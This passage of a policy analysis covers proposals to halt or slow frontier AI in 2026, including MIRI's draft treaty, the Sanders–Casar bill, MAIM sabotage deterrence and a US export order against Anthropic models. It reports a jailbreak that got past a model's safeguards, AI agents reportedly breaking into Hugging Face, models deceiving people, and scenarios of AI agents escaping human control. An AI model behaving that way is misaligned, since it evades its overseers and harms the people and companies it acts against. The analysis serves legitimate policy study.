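- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model freely.
- A model that existed before the agreement may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

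These limits are strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025. Training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the legal maximum.

The draft also requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. The chip limit supports the training limit. One H100 can perform about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the largest unmonitored cluster would need:

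10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years

Real training runs use only part of a chip's top speed. At 40% of that speed, the run would take five years. But the same cluster could pass the 10²² threshold in less than three weeks, so a small group could easily break the approval rule without anyone noticing.

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council. The council would appoint a director-general to run the Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, oversee their use and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency, the director-general could change the training limits for 30 days without the council's approval. Otherwise the council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

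The council would also approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Read literally, the consensus rule would let China and the United States each block inspections of their own sites, so each country's own intelligence work would be essential. Under the draft, intelligence agencies would help find existing chips, alongside police, supply-chain records and whistleblowers. The draft also supports independent American and Chinese efforts to check on each other. The CIA's job would therefore change from estimating when China might reach transformative AI to looking for evidence that China was still trying to develop it.

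Under the draft, the parties would presume that any unauthorised development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence, so an agency would not have to prove what a secret project was for. This avoids disputes over intent like the one about Iraq's aluminium tubes, though an agency could still be wrong about whether the project existed.

### Checking research as well as chips

Counting chips would become less useful if researchers kept finding better methods. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, keeping the same control over what people could build would mean lowering the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would end up trying to monitor ordinary computers. MIRI's draft therefore bans research that would advance frontier AI or make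 the agreement harder to verify.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026 by Aaron Scher of MIRI, lists 28 ways to support such a ban. The table shows the main things inspectors would have to check.

| What to check | Main methods | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence work | Easy to start, but small hidden data centres may escape notice |
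| Work at known AI companies | Resident auditors, AI review of code | Auditors have precedents; an AI reviewer could be fooled or miss code |
| New methods in approved training runs | Review of all training code | Works only on monitored chips |
| AI models doing forbidden research | Software that screens prompts and answers | Easy for a company to add, hard to prove to outsiders that it covers everything |
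| Improved training data | Logs and tests of what a model learned from | Needs more research |
| Leaked weights and methods | Better company security | Unlikely to stop a well-resourced state |

Some of these methods have precedents in other fields. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects because of their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for a whistleblower's whole family. The precedent for challenge inspections is less encouraging, because no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded one, even though members can do so at any site in another member state, which cannot refuse.

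Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Barnett found that eight H100s can be enough to develop a new method, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. A hidden group would still struggle to make full use of its discoveries, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and inspectors reviewing training code on big, monitored clusters could notice an unfamiliar method.

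A ban could also work without catching everyone, because most companies and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, ten years at 10% would produce roughly as much improvement as one year does now. The estimate may be too low once AI can do the research, because a secret project would then need chips but no rare experts.

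AI could also help inspectors by reading a company's code and reporting only violations, which would be less intrusive than having a foreign official read everything. People also object less to constant surveillance of AI models than of human researchers. But Scher warns that governments could misuse several of the methods for political repression. This risk is small for whistleblower programmes but much larger for monitoring software on researchers' computers, which would be hard to limit in a country without independent courts.

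### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was ready.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. That is ten times MIRI's limit, so developers could still train a model like DeepSeek-R1. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

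The bill also bans systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed characteristics include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If a system had any one of them, no one could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even inside a company. The bill would therefore cover internal use, which Executive Order 14409 does not.

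*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, proposes prison terms of up to 20 years for offenders and compares them to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors said in their own announcement that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which closely matches the first trait on the list. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

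The magazine is right about the wording. Researchers have repeatedly caught existing models deceiving people, and "possess" might cover anyone who had downloaded such a model. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors probably don't intend a ban that broad. They could replace the traits with measured thresholds, but those would also be hard to set. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up covered such a wide range that a jury might reasonably decide the high end counted as "greatly" accelerated and the low end did not.

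In November, the day after METR published that estimate, Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement alone. He thought a "skinny bill" might win some Republican votes in the next Congress. Such a bill would target the development that most worries forecasters, but Casar would first have to define recursive self-improvement, because the September bill uses the term once without defining it.

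Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the September bill, though it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Some supporters of strict regulation opposed it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wanted an AI agency and thought a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he rejected a permanent ban by one country.

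### Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown

The heads of some AI companies have also asked for a slower pace. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown in an essay, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He proposed that AI companies slow development so that safety measures could catch up. He warned that large groups of AI agents might escape human control and seize the internet, perhaps within six months, and wrote that "we must make wise use of the time we gain", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

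Amodei sought a middle course between AI's benefits and its dangers, while MIRI wants a halt that could last decades. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies had asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress later proposed that American officials use their AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

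Anthropic had explained in June why it wanted such a capacity. Quartz (2026) reported that co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote in a post that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Clark compared the situation to driving a car with no brake. According to To Vima, the post included internal figures on the speed of Anthropic's progress and suggested that the company's models were heading towards recursive self-improvement.

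A voluntary slowdown has the same weakness as the NSA's informal requests, because each company has to trust its rivals. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, which suggests how much a company would give up by slowing down alone.

### If only one country stops

The most common objection to an American pause is that China would carry on, and MIRI largely agrees. In late 2025 it estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

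Trump draws the opposite lesson from the same competition, telling the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeating his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He and MIRI agree that superintelligence would be decisive but disagree about whether the country that built it could control it. If it could, a pause might give China lasting military superiority, but if it couldn't, superintelligence would be equally disastrous whichever country built it first.

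That last point is a good reason to seek an international halt but a weak reason for one country to halt alone. A Chinese superintelligence that escaped control would kill Americans too, and a long American pause would not prevent those deaths if China went on to build one.

Supporters of a national pause have better replies. The six-month estimate is for how long a Chinese company would need to catch up, and pulling ahead could take longer. If the NSA is right that distillation is central to Chinese developers' strategy, a pause would slow them too, because they would have no better American models to copy. A pause would also give American companies time to secure their model weights before building more dangerous models. These replies are much weaker if China has good unreleased models, or if AI can soon take over AI research, because a company that had caught up could then pull ahead within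 months.

Washington could also use a short pause to open negotiations. A three-month pause would use up about half of a six-month lead, and the government could end it if Beijing refused inspections. The Act has no such condition. It directs American officials to pursue international agreements and export controls, but the pause at home would begin at once, regardless of what China did. When people objected that a mandatory pause should wait for a treaty, Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a fair argument for binding American companies, but it doesn't answer the objection about China.

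Some industry leaders have said they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms. He had also said he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian states to stop. A government would find out whether they would agree only by making an offer, and verification that both sides trusted would make the offer much easier to accept. If a state refused, the coalition would have to choose between sanctions and riskier ways to disrupt that state's AI work.

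### Weights that are already public

Anthropic can switch off its own service, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. A treaty would not delete the copies of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that people around the world may have.

MIRI's draft partly addresses existing models by limiting their further training to 10²³ FLOP. The limit should slow attempts to improve them substantially, but it does not stop people from running them as they are. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, and a few chips are enough to run many capable models. That is tolerable if released models are merely useful, but it would be a serious gap in the agreement if one of them could do AI research by itself.

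Scher suggests allowing chips to run only approved models. The nearest precedent is copy-protection software for films and music, which has a poor record. Chips already in private hands would also lack the controls unless someone found and modified them.

MIRI replies that governments should stop development before such a model exists. It wrote in 2025 that an agreement made soon would probably work, but that delay would reduce its chances. In November 2026, METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, although it did not think AI could yet do the most important research alone. Governments may therefore have little time left for MIRI's version of the plan. If they act too late, they could still try to keep the most capable weights from spreading, since the leading American models remain private. They would then have to control how people run models as well as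 how they train them, which would require far more surveillance.

### How a halt would end

The Act would ban superintelligence permanently, but its pause on other advanced AI would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore shorten the pause by hiring quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a firmer condition for ending a moratorium on new AI data centres. Their bill would allow construction to resume only after Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This would prevent officials from ending the moratorium quietly, but a deadlocked Congress could leave it in place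 for years after it was no longer needed.

MIRI suggests several conditions for lifting an international halt, though it admits that the details are open to debate. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, and experts would need to agree that their methods worked. Governments would also need strong protection against misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development. Since the Executive Council works by consensus, either the United States or China could presumably keep the halt in place by refusing to agree that the conditions had been met.

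Critics of a long halt argue that AI could do much of the safety research, so a short pause might be enough. MIRI replies that an early AI system might not be able to solve the safety problem, and that people could not safely rely on its answers if it had goals of its own. MIRI thinks a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but wants governments to prepare for a much longer one in case the problem proves hard.

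A halt could also collapse earlier than planned. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips to run existing AI, a government that left the agreement could quickly restart large training runs. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might delay a restart by a decade or more, but it would take away much of the AI that people already rely on. MIRI chose the milder version, which depends on inspectors noticing a violation in time. A leader who suspected a secret foreign project might still break the agreement first, and a mistaken intelligence report could be enough to cause this.

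## Deterring or sabotaging foreign projects

If a rival refused to join a halt, a government could try to slow the rival's AI project by cutting off its supply of chips, threatening retaliation, secretly sabotaging the project or bombing its data centres. The measures that work faster carry a greater risk of war.

### Tighter chip controls

The United States could tighten its limits on chip sales to China, do more to catch smugglers, or press the few companies that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines to stop supplying China altogether. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that powerful states could block these supply chains for months or years.

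Even a complete cut-off would take effect slowly, because China would keep the chips it had. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and better methods add a threefold gain, the effective compute behind a Chinese project would grow in one year by roughly:

- 5 × 3 = 15 times with new chips
- 1 × 3 = 3 times without them

After three months, the project would still have about two-thirds of the effective compute it could otherwise have had, but after a year it would have only a fifth. Chip controls would therefore seriously hinder a project that is years from transformative AI but do little to slow one that is nearly finished. Smuggling and Chinese-made chips would weaken the controls further.

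A cut-off could also raise the risk of war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. China would lose less from a war that destroyed TSMC's factories there if it could no longer buy anything from them.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

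The best-known argument for threatening sabotage is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, echoing mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

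Their argument has five steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop new weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals, and might even defeat their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the superintelligence, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rivals would therefore see its project as a threat to their survival whether it succeeded or failed.
3. They could watch the project, because it would need enormous data centres and most developers have poor security.
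4. They could also disrupt it, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres.
5. The leading state would foresee this and not try for a monopoly.

In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt ask American readers to imagine that China is in the lead and close to self-improving AI. Few of them would want the US government to wait and see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries may by default threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and that the threats alone might make them restrain their own.

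All of this depends on intelligence. A state has to detect a rival's bid for dominance while there is still time to stop it, and the rival has to believe that the state can do so. Suppose Chinese spies could follow OpenAI's research closely but Washington thought they couldn't. The Americans would carry on, and Beijing would have to attack or give way. To deter the Americans, Beijing would need to reveal some of what it knew, which could expose its sources, something intelligence agencies usually try hard to avoid.

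MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state would disrupt a rival's project before the rival could use it, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that secret sabotage could still deter, since a developer has less reason to start a project it expects to fail, no matter who would sabotage it.

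To make the arrangement more stable, the strategy's supporters recommend inspections, clear steps of escalation and data centres far from cities. They also warn governments against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. American policy in 2026, however, favours stronger protection, and NSPM-11 tells agencies to help companies improve data centre security. Leaving a project open to Chinese sabotage could also leave it open to criminals, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls for keeping powerful AI away from terrorists.

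### Unclear thresholds

AI improves gradually, so a dangerous advance is harder to recognize than a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect a "salami slicing" problem, in which the leading state advances in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold at a large fleet of AI agents doing AI research with no human involvement.

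That may be too late. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the distance between acceptable uses, such as writing software, and a decisive military advantage could be very short. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threat can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

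The comparison with the power grid is weak because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a foreign agency would struggle to tell heavily assisted research from fully automated research. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could estimate the company's speed-up only within a wide range, and a foreign agency with a few informants would know much less.

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. But MIRI points out that this is circular, because the threat is credible only if the state making it can already see enough to know when to carry it out. A state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look a lot like blackmail. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at chip manufacturing or large concentrations of compute, even though this would delay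 some of AI's benefits.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) considers the consequences of misjudging a rival's AI progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, or they might miss a new training method and do nothing. Because false alarms can outnumber true ones, a state that attacked after every alarm could often hit a project that was not close to superintelligence. Rivals would also have a reason to spread false information, and spying to monitor a project would look the same as spying to copy it.

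### Dispersed compute and the limits of sabotage

A developer could restart a sabotaged training run from a saved copy or move it to other data centres, and an attack on hardware would probably not reach all of the developer's chips. MIRI therefore expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

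An attacker might not need to hit every site, since the most advanced training runs use a small number of very large ones. Hendrycks and Khoja add that defending a project would take time and money that its developer could otherwise spend on research. This is a good reason to expect some delay, though it applies less to a model that has already finished training and can run on a few chips.

Threatening to attack a state's AI programme may also fail to deter it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the state loses its programme whether it gives in or carries on and is attacked, but carrying on gives it some chance of success. Unless the attacker threatens something worse than the loss of the programme, the state may as well continue.

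Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because mild attacks would show how seriously its rivals took the matter and a refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They hope to delay superintelligence for some years while states build a more reliable verification system. A few years could be very valuable, but claiming that MAIM would delay superintelligence is more modest than claiming that the threat would prevent the race. The attacker would have to keep sabotaging the project or threaten more than the project, and either would increase the risk of war.

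### Escalation and early strikes

Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Because that threshold was unclear, China's leaders might decide that living with American superintelligence was safer than risking nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack against it. Washington could also dismiss a sincere Chinese threat as a bluff.

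Uncertainty could also make it advantageous to attack first. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side fears being attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack before its rival does. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They accept that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the fear, but a government that adopted it would prepare attacks and expect its rival to do the same, which could make a false alarm more dangerous.

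*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examined three scenarios and judged the overall probability of a preventive attack low. Surprisingly, it found that a state would be relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, so the leading country might be the one to worry about.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the case where the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war:

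0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are one researcher's guesses, but someone who gave each step an 80% chance would still put the chance of the whole sequence at only about 51%. A president would need more confidence than that before relying on MAIM to prevent a race.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have often used sabotage and air strikes against nuclear programmes, with mixed results.

| Case | What it achieved | What it did not achieve |
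|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981: Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Destroyed the reactor before it began operating | Iraq expanded its secret work on enriching uranium |
| Syria, 2007: Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor | Ended the project; Syria is not known to have rebuilt it | Left unclear how far Syria's wider nuclear plans went |
| Iran, about 2009–10: the Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges | Probably disabled about 1,000 machines without a war | Iran replaced them and had installed about 19,000 in total by late 2013 |
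| Iran, 2025: the United States bombed Fordow and two other sites | Badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who lost track of much of its enriched uranium |

The Syrian strike worked best, partly because the target was a single building. Israel and the United States had much the same evidence but reached different decisions. American analysts were highly confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it. Israel attacked alone and did not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than a decade, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

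Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed together, is closer to what MAIM's supporters have in mind. MIRI estimates that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A similar attack on an AI project might delay it by a few months. Such a delay would have meant little to a nuclear programme lasting decades, but it could matter more in AI if the attacker used the time to secure its own models or negotiate.

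The attacks on Iraq and Iran suggest that a government that survives an attack may also hide what remains, leaving the attacker knowing less about the next project than about the one it attacked. AI developers could disperse their work more easily than Iran could move an enrichment plant.

None of the targets in the table had nuclear weapons. A closer precedent for an attack on China is the strike on its nuclear sites that officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson considered before it had a bomb. In September 1964 Johnson's advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than start an unprovoked attack. China tested one the next month, and the two countries have avoided nuclear war since. People who think superintelligence would give its owner permanent control of the world will find this less comforting, but China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads, and attacking it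 would be far riskier than it was in 1964.

### Reassurance and resilience

Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its data centres and essential services harder to disrupt. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, so that no single moment would give one country complete control.

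In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience. They want the United States to prepare for several possible routes to AGI without trying to win or slow the race.

A country that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to strike first. But Mazarr's plan includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, and if both countries did this, each would have more trouble monitoring the other. The plan also depends heavily on AI progressing gradually. If AI began to improve itself quickly, as some forecasters expected in late 2026, a promise of restraint might not reassure the country that was behind.

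The underlying fear is that the United States might use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling". Delaney suggests writing into American models' instructions that they must not help overthrow foreign governments. But Beijing would have trouble checking that the instructions were real and that nobody would change them later.

Specialised hardware could make some promises easier to check. Aarne and Petrie describe security processors that report how an AI chip is being used. The two blocs could each build one, and the device would lock if their outputs disagreed, so neither side would need to trust the other's processor. Both sides would still have to trust the casing that protected the processors. Such a system would also take time to set up, so it would be little help to a president who had just received a warning.

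Simpler measures could start sooner. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Washington and Beijing could give notice of training runs above an agreed size, although each would worry about telling the other where to spy. They could also share tests for dangers that threaten both, such as a model evading human control or helping terrorists make a biological weapon. Tests of a model's hacking ability would be harder to share because they could reveal ways to attack.

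### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi went further during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, setting up a government dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "AI". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

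The United States and China also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as both governments confirmed in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The quoted statements do not define an "incident" or promise shared testing, an end to sabotage or notice of large training runs. The channel could still be useful if American AI agents broke into a Chinese company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, because Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. Beijing might not believe the explanation, or even take the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined to speak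 to his American counterpart.

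## What governments could lawfully order today

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models. The order lasted 18 days, and no court is known to have ruled on whether it was legal. Other American laws let officials demand information, require companies to fill military orders first, or exclude a company from government work. None of them clearly lets a president stop a training run, and a president would almost certainly need approval from Congress to take over an AI company.

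### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one model, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work, under the Project Glasswing scheme.

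At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. Such a letter requires a named company to get a licence for an export, and it takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

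Commerce had often used such letters to stop American companies from selling chips to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

The order also reduced the government's own access to Mythos 5. A week later, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose the model, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The agency's network testers had reportedly used Mythos through Project Glasswing. The NSA may have kept some earlier versions under separate arrangements.

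On 26 June, a second letter let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Commerce lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The disputed jailbreak

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks. In that account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export order as a reluctant last resort.

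Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

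If Anthropic is right, foreigners could get elsewhere everything the order denied them. The company had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but other researchers could check it, and the government published no evidence against it. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which made it look as if officials were singling out a company they were already fighting in court.

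Officials may have had another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this. If the report is true, it would be a much stronger reason for controls on Mythos 5 than the Amazon jailbreak was for controls on Fable 5.

Hoefer distinguishes two tests for restricting a model: whether it adds to what an adversary can already do, and whether it has a dangerous ability at all. To apply the first, officials need up-to-date knowledge of every rival model. The second is easier to apply but could cover nearly every frontier model. The first seems right for a model that finds minor software flaws many other models can also find. The case for acting on the ability alone is stronger for a model that could automate AI research, because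 nobody could recall the weights after a leak.

To end the dispute, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to important new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and a significant amount of compute for government testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation, but the export order gave officials leverage to obtain access that Executive Order 14409 only lets them request.

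### Whether using a model is an export

The government's legal case had three steps:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
2. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
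3. Letting a foreigner use an AI model counts as releasing its technology.

The third step is the weakest. Users of Fable 5 send it questions and receive answers, but never see the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export.

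Commerce could answer that foreign users might copy the model by distillation. The law review compares this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. The NSA's advisory on Chinese distillation gives the government a stronger factual case than this comparison suggests, but the case is for blocking particular Chinese companies.

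The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about those services, but finds no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner, as the order did.

Rozenshtein, a law professor writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He thought export law would fit the model weights best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. He also suggested that Commerce might control particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as technology. The letter did not take that approach, since it named the models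 and no specific kind of answer.

Congress may settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' access to American technology over a network. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Commerce did not yet have this power. If the bill became law, a similar order would be much easier to defend.

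On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Such cases are hard to win because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual form of judicial review. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the court had little left to undo. The next company to receive such a letter would therefore face similar legal uncertainty.

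Commerce may also struggle to repeat the effect. American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, so a company that checked nationality could obey an identical letter and keep serving Americans. The letter also would not stop American citizens from training the next model. Barring foreign staff could slow the work considerably, but many of those employees might leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports Gary Marcus's warning that Chinese-born researchers could return to China.

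### The Defense Production Act

Officials have come closer to compelling an AI company under the Defense Production Act of 1950 than under any other law. Title I of the act lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include homeland security.

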